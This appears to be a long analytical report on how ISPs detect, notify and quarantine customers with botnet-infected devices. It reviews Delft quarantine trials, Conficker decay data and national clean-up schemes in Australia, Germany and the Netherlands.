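Counting IP addresses can greatly overstate the number of infected machines. When researchers took over the Torpig botnet for ten days, they saw connections from about 1.2 million addresses, but only about 183,000 machines when they counted the identifiers Torpig gave each one. One computer had used 694 addresses. ACMA also cites the research's finding that Germany had fewer than half as many infected machines as the United States but twice as many addresses. To compare countries fairly, Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses seen in an average hour, since a machine has little time to change address in that period.

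#### Devices share an address

A home router usually presents every device behind it to the internet as a single address. The report therefore identifies only the household's account, and the household has to work out whether the infected device is the laptop, the television or a visitor's phone. Çetin, Altena and colleagues (2018) point out in *Let Me Out!* that customers may clean an uninfected device and send the ISP proof that they cleaned it. ISPs asked ACMA for more detail about each infection, as Computerworld reported in *ISPs request changes to Australian Internet Security Initiative*.

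Offices have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2009, more than 600 people at ACMA shared one address. Some ISPs also put many customers behind one address, a practice so widespread in India that Asghari and colleagues left the country out of their analysis. In that case, an address and a time identify a customer only if the report and the ISP's log also record the port number, which distinguishes connections that share an address.

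#### Many infections never reach the feed

Some bots stay quiet for days, and even an active one can't be detected while the computer's owner has it switched off or is away on holiday. Feed operators need new detection methods for new malware. Their suppliers also have technical failures, so a fall in reports may only mean that data is missing, as iTnews' *Aussie ISPs still seeing users with Zeus infections* noted.

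In June 2009 ACMA sent out an average of 10,448 reports a day, equal to about 0.16 per cent of Australia's home internet connections, which it thought was probably a lower bound. An estimate quoted by Britain's House of Lords was that five per cent of all computers were in botnets, a share some thirty times higher. ACMA counted addresses seen in one day, while the other estimate covered every infected computer, active or not. The gap between the two figures is therefore not a reliable measure of what share of infections ACMA missed, but it does show how uncertain the size of the problem was.

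### Which reports led to action

Once an ISP has matched a report to a customer, it has to decide whether one sighting is enough to act on. The Australian code set no rule on this. ACMA sent ISPs daily reports and, to pick out persistent infections, a weekly list of addresses that had appeared in those reports at least ten times in the previous fortnight. About a third of the ISPs that ACMA interviewed acted only on the weekly list, although ACMA estimated that it contained fewer than 5 per cent of the compromises in the daily reports.

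ISPs had an understandable reason to prefer the shorter list. A large ISP could receive 2,000 reports a day, too many to follow up by phone, and some large and medium-sized ISPs told ACMA that lack of resources was their main obstacle. But the list was a poor way to choose which customers to help. It was based on how often an address was sighted, so a machine whose address changed daily could stay infected for months without being listed, while a similar machine with a stable address could be listed within two weeks. According to the Australian Government, even listed infections had lasted at least two weeks before the ISP told the customer. In a survey for the same review, 60 per cent of customers who had never had an infected computer expected to be told immediately, and another 31 per cent within a day.

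The "third" comes from interviews with 24 of the scheme's 123 participants, according to ACMA's *The Australian internet security initiative*, so it represents about eight organisations. The 5 per cent may well understate the share of infected machines on the list, because ACMA could not tell when several addresses belonged to one machine, and changing addresses would have inflated the number of compromises in the daily reports. Even so, the true share was probably too low to justify the practice.

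An ISP can remedy this fairly simply by counting sightings by customer. It already has the log that links each address to an account, so it can recognise the same household under ten different addresses. The Australian Government similarly said that ISPs should be able to identify customers who remained infected.

A European ISP with several million customers had a stricter system but still left many infected customers out of quarantine. Çetin and colleagues compared the Shadowserver reports it received in 2017 with its quarantine records. One feed identified 1,620 infected customers, and the ISP quarantined 59 per cent of them. Another, based on sinkholes, identified 1,598, and the ISP quarantined 22 per cent. Most of the quarantined customers went on to clean their machines, so the low coverage matters.

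The researchers give several reasons for the gap. The ISP did not quarantine business or mobile customers, and it quarantined no one at weekends or while the system was down for maintenance. Staff also made exceptions for ransomware, which locks the owner's files and demands payment. Those owners already knew about the infection, and cutting off their internet access might have removed their only way to recover the files.

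These reasons do not obviously explain why the sinkhole feed led to so much less action. One possibility is that many of its entries did not include the malware's name, which would have left the ISP with little useful advice to offer.

### False positives

A reported machine may not be infected. Even if it is, the ISP may trace it to the wrong household, for instance by misreading the report's time zone and looking up whoever had the IP address an hour earlier.

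ACMA tried to prevent the first kind of mistake by passing on only data in which it had very high confidence, but it acknowledged that much of the data it held back would have contained genuine infections. Telstra, Australia's largest ISP, told the parliamentary committee that it collected reports from many sources, which helped it check for false positives. But the sources overlap so little that an ISP requiring two independent reports before acting would miss most infections.

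The error rate is much less clear. ACMA wrote of "a very low likelihood of a false positive", but this was a judgement about its sources, not a measured rate. Measuring one would be difficult, because a customer who scans a computer and finds nothing has not shown that the report was wrong. The scanner may not recognise the malware, another program may have removed it since the sighting, or the infection may be on another device, such as a television. This uncertainty matters more if the ISP is about to disconnect a household because of one entry in a feed than if it only sends an email.

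## What happens when a customer is warned or cut off

Once an ISP has traced an infection to a customer, it can send only a warning, or it can restrict the connection until the customer responds. Most of the evidence comparing the two comes from four studies led by researchers at Delft University of Technology, who worked with European ISPs between 2017 and 2019. The quarantine systems in these studies are so similar that all four may concern the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from four separate ISPs would be.

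### Ways to deliver a warning

Email is cheap, but Livingood and colleagues list many ways it can fail. The customer may not use the address that the ISP has on file, or a spam filter may catch the message. Criminals send fake warnings in ISPs' names, so a careful customer may ignore a real one. An intruder who has stolen the customer's email password can delete the warning. A phone call suits urgent cases but takes up staff time, and the person who answers may not know what to do. Letters are slow, and a text message has little room for instructions. Livingood and colleagues therefore advise ISPs to use several methods and not to let customers opt out of all warnings.

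Even people who have asked for a diagnosis often do not follow it up. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa et al., 2025) describes a free Japanese website that checks a visitor's home devices for malware and security flaws. The site told 171 users that they had an infected device. Only 67 came back for another check, and 59 of those had improved. The paper reports a success rate of 88 per cent, which counts only the users who returned. The 59 were 35 per cent of everyone notified, though some of the others may have fixed the problem without returning. In a small follow-up survey of users with unresolved problems, 30 per cent of those who had not tried to fix them said they did not know how.

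### Inside a walled garden

A walled garden is much harder to overlook. It is a restricted network in which a customer can reach only a notice page and a short list of permitted sites. The ISP that Çetin and colleagues studied in 2018 used one for its home broadband customers, and it worked as follows:

1. **Entry.** The ISP receives a report of an infection, checks that it meets its rules on reliability, age and type of customer, and moves the connection into the walled garden.
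2. **Notice.** When anyone in the household opens a web page, the browser shows a page that describes the infection and explains how to remove it. The ISP emails the same information to the customer.
3. **Clean-up.** The household can still reach 41 websites, including antivirus companies, Microsoft's updates, webmail and online banks.
4. **Proof.** The customer fills in a form describing what they did, and can paste in the results of an antivirus scan.
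5. **Exit.** The customer leaves by self-release, by asking staff or by waiting 30 days.

Self-release lets customers end a quarantine without having to show that they have fixed the problem. Submitting a form restores the connection immediately, even if the form is empty, according to *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021). A customer can do this twice within 30 days. If the ISP quarantines them a third time in that period, they have to contact its staff, who may ask for evidence such as a scan log before restoring the connection. Customers who neither release themselves nor contact the staff get their connection back automatically after 30 days.

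None of these exits involves a real check. The staff cannot inspect the devices in a customer's home, so they learn that a clean-up has failed only when the customer appears in an abuse feed again. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) describes a stricter version, in which customers must install security software and pass a network scan before they can leave. Livingood and colleagues doubt that this is always feasible, because some malware hides from scanners and several devices may share one internet address.

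### Strict and leaky versions

Livingood and colleagues call a walled garden "strict" if it blocks most of the internet, as this one did, and "leaky" if it blocks only destinations known to be malicious. A leaky one might show the notice every ten minutes, or on one web request in five.

A strict walled garden immediately stops most of the bot's traffic, including its instructions from the controller. It also blocks services unrelated to the infection. Someone using a games console or an internet phone may lose service without seeing the notice, because neither device has a web browser open. The ISP can exempt some services, but the list of exceptions may become long and laborious to maintain. A leaky walled garden causes less disruption, but the customer may take longer to notice it, and the bot can do more damage in the meantime.

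The industry's own rules for limiting the disruption are in *Best Common Practices for the Use of a Walled Garden* (2007, updated 2015), by the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG). The ISP must tell customers clearly why they are in the walled garden and how to get out, in a notice that includes something to show it is genuine, such as the customer's account number. Customers must be able to download software patches. The ISP must also leave internet phone service alone, so that people can call for help in an emergency, and must allow at least a temporary exit to reach emergency services online. These emergency provisions address part of the concern that led Charney to drop his proposal for ISP quarantine.

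M3AAWG also recommends "instant escape based on trust", which can mean letting customers use the connection as it is for a limited time. The industry's recommended design therefore includes self-release. The Delft researchers could measure whether customers abuse it.

### What 1,208 quarantined customers did

Between April and October 2017, the ISP in the 2018 study quarantined 1,208 customers a total of 1,736 times. Çetin and colleagues compared its records with later reports from the Shadowserver Foundation. They counted a customer as clean if the same infection did not reappear within 30 days of release. The first quarantine ended as follows:

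| Way out | Customers | Clean, not seen again | Clean, later reinfected | Still infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-release | 805 | 67% | 4% | 29% |
| Release by staff | 361 | 72% | 3% | 25% |
| Expiry after 30 days | 42 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| All | 1,208 | 69% | 4% | 27% |

Overall, 73 per cent of customers removed the infection. The rate was 71 per cent among those who released themselves from quarantine and 75 per cent among those released by staff, even though customers could release themselves without removing the malware. The few who waited 30 days had the highest clean-up rate. The researchers could not explain this, but suggest that these customers may have needed little more than webmail, and that an automatic Windows update may eventually have removed the malware.

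Staff may have made a difference despite the similar results. Customers chose how to leave quarantine, and those who contacted the ISP may have had less technical skill or malware that was harder to remove. If so, they might have done worse without help. A fair test would have assigned customers at random to leave with or without staff help.

The gap was wider among the 303 customers whom the ISP quarantined a second time. Of those who released themselves again, 48 per cent removed the infection, compared with 63 per cent of those who went through staff. Self-releasing customers who stayed infected typically spent under four hours in this second quarantine, about half as long as those who cleaned up for good. Some had apparently learned how to get out without fixing anything. The ISP's rule that customers could release themselves twice before having to talk to staff therefore looks sensible,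 though the ISP could reasonably have required that conversation one quarantine earlier.

Most quarantines were short. More than half lasted less than a day, and a quarter lasted more than three days.

Some of the 73 per cent would have got rid of the malware anyway, perhaps through a routine update or by replacing the computer. The study cannot show how many, because it had no comparable group of infected customers whom the ISP left alone.

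### How much quarantine added

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) provided the missing comparison, but only for Mirai, the IoT malware. It reported on 220 infected customers of a European ISP, which had quarantined 97 of them with its standard notice. The researchers then randomly assigned the other 123 to quarantine with a clearer notice, an email without quarantine, or no notice for 14 days. They also followed customers of the ISP's business service and of its cheaper subsidiary brand, none of whom received warnings about Mirai.

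| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer notice (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, standard notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Subsidiary brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business service, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

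The researchers checked three sources of infection data for each customer. They kept checking for 21 days after the trial period and counted anyone who reappeared as still infected. This should have kept them from counting an infected device as clean just because it was temporarily inactive.

The best estimate is that quarantine raised the share of customers who were clean within two weeks from 74 to 92 per cent. Out of every 100 quarantined customers, about 74 would have been clean by then anyway, 18 became clean because of the quarantine, and 8 stayed infected. The ISP therefore had to quarantine five or six households for each additional one that got clean, but quarantine cleared about two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise have lasted beyond two weeks.

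This estimate is imprecise because the groups were small. The percentages correspond to 37 of 40 quarantined customers and 32 of the 43 who received no notice. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 34 percentage points. The researchers' own test compared how quickly infections disappeared in the two groups and gave a p-value of 0.036, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 28 if quarantine had no effect. Quarantine probably helped, but the effect could have been slight or very large.

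Email had no visible effect, but here too a trial of this size could easily have missed an improvement of ten points. The researchers later interviewed 16 people in the email group, and only half remembered receiving the message.

Quarantine had two benefits that the 14-day rates don't capture. Infections ended sooner, after a median of 26 hours instead of 66. A strict walled garden also blocks attacks while it lasts, even if the customer never removes the malware. This may matter more to the website under attack than the clean-up does.

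### Why so many recovered without a warning

Mirai usually sits in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removes it. The researchers infected seven devices in a laboratory, and a restart stopped the malware on every one. Restarts probably explain much of the recovery among customers who received no notice. Recovery was slower on the business service, which fits this explanation, because more of the devices there were routers, security cameras and videoconferencing equipment that companies tend to leave running.

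Restarting a device does not fix the weak password that let Mirai in. When the researchers reconnected the seven devices, six were reinfected, on average within 50 minutes. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group reappeared in the infection data over the following five months. Some may have unplugged the device for good or changed their router's settings. But most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

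The 18-point estimate therefore applies to malware that is unusually easy to remove. Customers whose malware survives a restart would presumably recover less often on their own, so quarantine could help more of them, but they would also find the clean-up harder. Owners of TV boxes that had malware installed at the factory may have no remedy except to unplug them.

### Did customers follow the instructions?

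The ISP did not know which of a customer's devices had Mirai, so its notice listed five general steps: find the internet-connected devices, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router to its factory settings and change the router's password.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether people did this. In May and June 2019 they randomly assigned 177 infected customers of a Dutch ISP and its subsidiary to quarantine, email or no notice for two weeks, and then interviewed 95 of them by phone. Because of a fault in the ISP's mail server, the emails to 43 of its customers never went out, so the researchers moved these people into the no-notice group. This left only 16 customers in the email group, all of them with the subsidiary.

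Of the 50 interviewees who had received a notice, 92 per cent took at least one of the five steps, but only 24 per cent took all five. Nine of the 39 quarantined customers got no further than identifying the device. These figures understate what customers did, because many found their own solution, such as unplugging the device, no longer using it or updating its software.

Among the people interviewed, 90 per cent of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 8 of the 11 who received an email and 23 of the 45 (51 per cent) who received no notice. The gap between quarantine and no notice was about 39 percentage points, twice as large as in the earlier Mirai trial. One reason may be that the researchers defined clean more strictly. They counted a customer as infected if any device in the home was still scanning the internet, even if other malware was responsible. The trial is further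 evidence that quarantine works, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Receiving the instructions mattered more than following them exactly. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that taking all five steps raised the probability of a clean-up by 32 per cent, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. Signs of other malware in the home lowered the probability by 54 per cent. In the earlier Mirai study, about a third of the quarantined customers told the ISP that they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does not clean an infected camera. But about 40 per cent of the quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5 per cent of those who received only an email. Losing the connection seems to make people keep trying until something works. When Rodríguez and colleagues asked quarantined customers why they had acted, three-quarters mentioned getting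 their internet back.

These customers may have had unusually strong technical skills. About a third of those interviewed thought the infected device was a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. The success rate could fall as internet-connected devices spread to less technical households.

### Customers who had nothing to remove

Attackers can use some devices without infecting them. An attacker can send a small request to a badly configured server and forge the return address, so that the server sends a much larger reply to the attacker's target. The owner usually doesn't notice, and has to change a setting rather than remove malware.

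*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,688 home customers with vulnerable servers in late 2017. The ISP's walled garden could hold only 100 customers at a time, and infected customers had priority. Once a week the ISP filled the spare places from a randomly ordered list of vulnerable customers, emailed some of the others and did nothing about the rest. This was close to a randomised experiment, although nobody had planned it as one.

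By the following January, 87 per cent of customers who were only quarantined had fixed the problem, compared with 75 per cent of those who were only emailed and 53 per cent of those who heard nothing. The rate was again nearly as high among customers who released themselves from quarantine (86 per cent) as among those released by staff (90 per cent).

The 53 per cent figure is almost certainly too high. Nearly 30 per cent of the customers who received no notice appeared in the data only once, perhaps because a visitor had briefly connected a laptop, and the researchers counted these cases as fixed. They also could not tell when a customer in this group had received a new internet address rather than removed the infection. Both problems barely affected the customers who received a notice, so the true benefit of quarantine was probably greater than the 34-point gap between 87 and 53 per cent.

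Email did much better here than in the first Mirai trial, and came within 12 points of quarantine. This comparison is more informative for an ISP choosing between the two, and its larger groups (169 customers with emails alone and 247 with quarantine alone) make it more reliable than either Mirai trial. However, the task was easier, because changing a setting on a known device is simpler than finding malware on an unknown one. For simple problems, an ISP could reasonably send an email first and quarantine only customers who do not respond.

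About 18 per cent of the customers who received a notice refused to act or denied that they had a problem. Most of them wanted to keep the setting. One had paid a technician to configure his modem for online games, and another said the change would stop him checking his security camera when he was out. These customers valued the setting that put others at risk, whereas people with infected computers rarely want to keep the malware. Their reactions may therefore be a better guide to how the operator of a useful AI agent would react.

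### Complaints and lost business

Quarantine leads many customers to contact the ISP. In the 2018 study, Çetin and colleagues read a sample of customers' messages and then searched the rest for typical keywords. The resulting counts are estimates, and one customer may appear in several rows:

| What customers said | Customers | Share of the 1,208 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more help | 323 | 27% |
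| Complained about losing service | 126 | 10% |
| Asked for a paid technician | 80 | 7% |
| Threatened to leave the ISP | 39 | 3% |
| Doubted that the notice was genuine | 19 | 2% |

The requests for help were often reasonable. Some customers found that the recommended software would not install, or that they could not download it from inside the walled garden. One unplugged a camera when the infected device was a video recorder, and was quarantined again. In a few cases, even a paid technician found no infection and reported a false alarm to the ISP, while the customer stayed in quarantine.

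The angriest customers were small businesses using home broadband, among them shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic. Their card terminals stopped working, so their own customers could not pay. Two shop owners said they had to close until the ISP restored the connection. Several businesses calculated their losses and asked the ISP to reimburse them. The researchers do not know how many of the 39 customers who threatened to leave did so, but the threat alone may deter an ISP from quarantining customers if its competitors do not.

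Çetin and colleagues suggest offering these businesses an affordable business subscription, which would keep them out of the walled garden. This would reduce complaints, but it would harm everyone else by exempting some of the longest-lasting infections from quarantine. In the Mirai study, customers of the business service stayed infected for a median of 198 hours, three times as long as home customers who received no notice. A leaky walled garden that kept payment systems working might be a better compromise.

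A clearer notice may also reduce complaints and requests for help. In the Mirai study, 13 per cent of customers who received the standard notice complained about the disruption, but only one of the 40 who received the clearer version did. The share who asked for help fell from 42 to 20 per cent. Çetin and colleagues caution that the clearer notice came several months later, when news coverage may have made people more accepting.

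In the trial by Rodríguez and colleagues, 24 of the 39 quarantined customers interviewed were satisfied that the ISP had contacted them. Twelve said it should have warned them before cutting them off, and seven wanted its staff to be easier to reach. The abuse desk was closed at weekends, so a customer who had used both chances to release themselves from quarantine by Friday evening could stay quarantined until Monday. Warning customers first would give them time to make arrangements, but it would also leave the bot online for longer.

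### Ransomware and other exceptions

The ISP in the 2018 study sometimes left ransomware victims connected because they might need sites other than the 41 the walled garden allowed to recover their files. Staff also sometimes released a customer who needed a clean-up tool that the walled garden blocked. If the infection then reappeared in the abuse feed, they held off on a second quarantine to see whether the customer could fix it. In each case the ISP accepted some further risk to other people to give the customer a chance to recover.

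## Whether national schemes reduced infections

Quarantine helped individual customers, but a national scheme should also leave the country with fewer infected machines than it would have without the scheme. This is hard to test because governments did not decide at random whether to start a scheme, and infection rates also depend on a country's wealth, the software its people use and what attackers do. Most of the evidence comes from the Delft group that also ran the quarantine studies.

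### Large differences between ISPs

The earliest broad evidence comes from the spam-trap study, in which van Eeten and colleagues traced more than half of 138 million addresses to 50 ISPs. Ten ISPs accounted for about 30 per cent, while the 150 ISPs after the top 50 added only eight percentage points.

The number of customers with infected machines varied between ISPs, sometimes by a factor of a thousand. Among ISPs of similar size the gap was typically a hundredfold, and even within Germany or the United States it was at least tenfold. Companies in the same country face the same laws, so the researchers concluded that ISPs have considerable freedom in how they deal with infections. Part of the gap may come from using a spam trap to detect infections. Some ISPs block the channel that home computers use to send email directly, which can hide spam-sending bots from the trap without removing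 them.

The study by Van Eeten and colleagues tested the effect of public policy only indirectly. It used membership of the London Action Plan, an international network for enforcing anti-spam laws, as a sign that a government took cybersecurity seriously. It found fewer spam-sending addresses at ISPs in member countries, after allowing for factors such as the ISP's size and the country's rate of software piracy. The link was stronger for large ISPs, which governments can reach more easily.

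The result was not robust. When the researchers let the effect of membership vary with education and piracy, its coefficient changed from negative to positive. The positive coefficient applies only to a hypothetical country that scores zero on both measures, so it does not directly contradict the earlier result, but it makes the overall effect hard to interpret. The authors describe their evidence for public policy as limited. The evidence is even more limited for clean-up schemes, because the data end in 2008, before the German centre or the Australian code existed.

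Scale was a problem, according to the same paper. If 1 to 5 per cent of its customers were infected, the large ISP that contacted about 1,000 customers a month would have had 40,000 to 200,000 infected customers, and was reaching 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of them each month.

### Why an abandoned botnet makes a good test

A botnet may shrink because owners cleaned their machines or because the attackers lost interest in recruiting new ones. Conficker largely avoids this ambiguity because Microsoft had released a patch by the time the worm appeared, defenders cut most of the bots off from their controllers in early 2009, and the attackers later abandoned the botnet.

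The worm kept spreading by itself until around the end of 2010, when it seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. After that, the number of infected machines fell mainly because people cleaned or replaced their computers. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole logs to compare this decline in 62 countries up to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm appeared.

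They described each country's infections with a curve in two parts:

- Before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- From the peak onwards: bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − tₚ))

The first part is logistic growth. Infections multiply quickly at first, at a rate set by r, then level off towards a limit, K, as the worm runs out of machines to infect. The midpoint of this growth is t₀. The second part starts at the peak, at time tₚ, when there are H bots. From then on the botnet loses a constant proportion of its machines each week, at a rate set by γ (gamma).

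The researchers had first tried standard epidemic models. The basic version assumes that a machine cannot be infected twice, although some companies had serious trouble with reinfection. For some countries, quite different parameter values fitted the data equally well, which would have made comparisons between countries meaningless. The two-part curve does not describe how the worm spreads, but it fitted the data closely in every country.

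The median value of γ was 0.009 a week, which means that the median country lost about 37 per cent of its infected machines in a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 0.37). At that rate, the number of infected machines halves in about 77 weeks. The slowest countries lost about 23 per cent a year and the fastest lost more than 50 per cent.

### Countries with schemes did no better

An OECD report listed six countries with active schemes in late 2011: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Asghari and colleagues found no clear sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries, as it should have if the schemes worked. Some of them had low infection peaks, but so did similarly wealthy countries without schemes.

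A statistical test of the decay rates gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the schemes made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 54 per cent of the time.

Other national differences mattered much more. A country's digital development and software piracy rate together explained 78 per cent of the variation in peak infections, after the researchers adjusted for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Peak infections were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in similarly developed countries with low piracy. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software.

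In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. People with infected computers were apparently slower than average to replace or upgrade them. Warnings may also be least likely to reach these people.

### How much the Conficker result proves

The result is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but the test could easily have missed a modest benefit because only six of the 62 countries had schemes. For the difference to be statistically significant, those six would have had to outpace the others in roughly three-quarters of all pairings of a country with a scheme and a country without one.

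Staff at eco, the industry association behind the German centre, told Asghari and colleagues that much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. The researchers report this but do not respond to it. Early work by ISPs could have lowered Germany's peak and left mostly infections that were hard to remove, which would make the later decline look slow. This might reflect well on the German ISPs, but it is not evidence that the centre reduced infections, because the work was done before the centre opened.

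The researchers found that most of the infections were within the ISPs' reach, rather than on, for instance, company or university networks. In 2010, retail ISPs' networks contained between 64 per cent (Japan) and 89 per cent (Germany) of the Conficker bots in each country with a scheme.

A more serious objection is that ISPs may have ignored Conficker because it was no longer dangerous. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said that ISPs did receive the Conficker reports, but the researchers accept that ISPs may not have acted on them. They reply that a scheme has failed in an important respect if it cannot get ISPs to act on reliable reports, and that a machine with Conficker is also vulnerable to other malware.

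To support the second answer, the researchers compared the Conficker logs with those of GameOver Zeus, a more recent botnet that stole login details. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 284,000 addresses appeared in both sets of logs. That was 15 per cent of all GameOver Zeus addresses, or 6 per cent when they compared the logs day by day to limit the effect of changing addresses. Both figures are high for two infections that each affected only a small share of internet users.

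The overlap looks smaller from an ISP's point of view. Only about 2.4 per cent of the 12 million addresses that the Conficker sinkhole recorded in those six weeks also appeared in the GameOver Zeus log. An ISP with a small abuse desk could reasonably have dealt with the GameOver Zeus reports first. The first answer is stronger, but it does not show whether schemes worked better against malware that ISPs took seriously.

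### The European support centres

*Statistical evaluation of the impact of the Pilot* (Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2015) later assessed the EU project that had extended the German approach to other countries. It compared eight countries that had national support centres (Germany, Spain, Italy, Croatia, Belgium, France, Portugal and Romania) with others in a group of 60, and also examined 265 ISPs. Besides Conficker and GameOver Zeus, it covered spam and two other types of malware, ZeroAccess and Morto.

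Researchers ranked countries by infected addresses per million broadband subscribers, with 60th place the cleanest. If national centres had made clean-up faster, the eight countries that had them should have moved closer to 60th. Their average rank for Conficker instead slipped from 33rd in 2011 to 31st in 2014, and for spam it was 38th in both years. Countries whose centres sent reports to ISPs did no better than those whose centres only gave advice.

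Most of the centres were too new for a fair test, as van Eeten and colleagues acknowledge, but Germany's had been running for about five years. In the country rankings, where a higher number is better, Germany improved from 45th to 48th for Conficker and from 16th to 41st for Morto, but slipped from 50th to 47th for spam. The large Morto gain is weak evidence, because the sinkhole recorded only about 50 German addresses a day and a small change could move the country many places. Rankings can also hide progress, because a country that improves at the same speed as the others keeps the same rank, and infections fell in most of the data sources.

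The evaluation also casts some doubt on the earlier picture of ISPs acting independently. In most of the eight countries, the ISPs within each country now had similar infection rates once the researchers allowed for size. Every Italian ISP, for example, had roughly ten times as many GameOver Zeus infections as an average ISP of its size. Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that ISPs follow their competitors and respond to pressure from public authorities, so a centre that persuaded a few leading companies might influence the rest. This is possible, but the same pattern would appear without any influence between companies if attackers targeted Italian customers or if those customers shared some risky habit.

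### A clearing house in the Netherlands

The Dutch case is more encouraging, though no more conclusive. Nine ISPs and two other organisations set up AbuseHUB, which collects reports of infected machines and passes them to its members, who serve over 90 per cent of the country's broadband market. The government helped to fund AbuseHUB and commissioned a study of its results, *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016).

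Members of the Dutch scheme AbuseHUB clearly received more and better data than before. Its effect on infections was harder to see because the Netherlands already had exceptionally few. The country ranked 60th of 62 for Conficker infections in every year from 2011 to 2014, so it could hardly improve its rank. Clean-up was a little faster than in comparable countries, but this was already true before AbuseHUB began operating. Van Eeten and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

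Infections fell faster among AbuseHUB members than among non-members. The members' share of Dutch infections dropped from about 80 per cent in 2010 to about 60 per cent. However, the 2010 figure came from fewer data sources, and the non-members included hosting companies and mobile operators, which have different machines and customers. Members had also chosen to join, so they may already have been trying harder to reduce infections. The comparison is consistent with AbuseHUB having helped, but it cannot separate AbuseHUB's effect from these other differences.

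The same evaluation compared three groups of countries: six with long-running schemes, eight with recent ones, and five with no scheme but a similar level of digital development. The table gives each group's average position among 60 countries in 2015, counting only infections on ISPs' networks. A higher number means cleaner networks.

| Data source | No scheme | Recent scheme | Long-running scheme | Netherlands |
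|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | 46 | 32 | 43 | 59 |
| Morto | 41 | 31 | 42 | 52 |
| GameOver Zeus (ordinary bots) | 40 | 37 | 32 | 57 |
| GameOver Zeus (relay bots) | 41 | 39 | 34 | 58 |
| Spam | 43 | 37 | 42 | 56 |
| ZeroAccess | 44 | 28 | 40 | 52 |

In Van Eeten and colleagues' figures, countries without a scheme were cleaner than those with long-running schemes on every source except Morto, where the two groups were one place apart. This contradicts their statement that countries with long-running schemes ranked better than the other two groups for everything except GameOver Zeus. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that long-running schemes lower infection rates. It doesn't show that schemes do harm either, since countries with worse problems may have been more likely to start one.

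Finland offers the strongest case for running a clean-up scheme over many years. It had the fewest infections of all 60 countries in nearly every source in the European evaluation. For Conficker, it had about 14 infected addresses per million subscribers, compared with 297 in Germany. Its automated reporting service had been running for almost a decade by then. Asghari and colleagues conclude that persistence works, and they may well be right. But Finland is one small, wealthy country, and none of the evaluations shows how many infections it would have had without the service.

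### The missing figures in Australia

Australia should have been a useful test, since most of its large ISPs had signed the same code and a regulator was already collecting daily reports. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, commented on proposals for a similar American code. He claimed that his organisation had just analysed the Australian experience and found the reductions in bots "insignificant". He thought an American version should aim for a 50 per cent reduction, and proposed counting the bots on each ISP's network every week or month as a constant incentive.

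Paller gave no figures and did not explain how his organisation had reached its conclusion, so his verdict carries little weight. His proposal for a count is more useful, because the regulator could have based one on the addresses it had already reported to each ISP. It would have needed to correct for changing addresses and for gaps in its data, as Asghari and colleagues later did for Conficker.

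The Australian Government took a more favourable view in its 2013 review, concluding that the code was "operating largely as intended". It was judging what ISPs were doing, and relied mainly on surveys and meetings. For example, all but one of the ISPs that answered the survey said they contacted customers with infected machines. The only clear figures the government had were the number of ISPs that had signed up and the share of users they served.

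The government conceded that it lacked the data to judge whether the code had reduced infections. The figures it wanted ISPs to report in future would show where the process broke down, but attributing a fall in infections to the code would still require a comparison group, because botnets shrink for many reasons. Conficker, for example, declined even in countries without a scheme.

### Why quarantine can work when schemes show no effect

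The findings of the customer trials and the national evaluations are compatible. The trials measured what happened to customers whom the ISP had quarantined or warned. The national figures also include the large number of people whom no ISP contacted.

The German centre handled about 250,000 customer cases in 54 months, or about 4,600 a month. Microsoft's figures for Windows computers suggest that one per cent of the country's 29 million broadband subscribers had an infected machine at any time, which would mean about 290,000 needed help. In Spain, the largest ISP, Telefónica, notified about 1,450 new customers a month, while one per cent of all Spanish subscribers was about 126,000.

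These comparisons probably exaggerate the shortfall. Telefónica could notify only its own customers, and people downloaded the German centre's removal tools more than 2.5 million times, often without a prompt from their ISP. Even so, ISPs appear to have contacted very few customers compared with the likely number of infections.

Quarantine can be highly effective and still leave national infection figures almost unchanged if ISPs apply it to few infected customers. Suppose a country has 10,000 infected customers, and quarantine produces 18 additional clean-ups within two weeks for every 100 customers quarantined, as in the first randomised Mirai trial. If ISPs quarantine 2 per cent of the infected customers, they gain 36 clean-ups, too few to show up in any national count. If they quarantine 59 per cent, the share that one European ISP managed for its best-covered feed, they gain more than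 1,000.

One reason so few did is that some ISPs set a high threshold for acting. Some Australian ISPs acted only on the weekly list of repeated sightings, and Dutch ISPs had earlier waited for two independent feeds to identify the same customer. Van Eeten and colleagues estimate that the Dutch rule would leave more than 90 per cent of reports without clean-up, because the feeds overlap so little.

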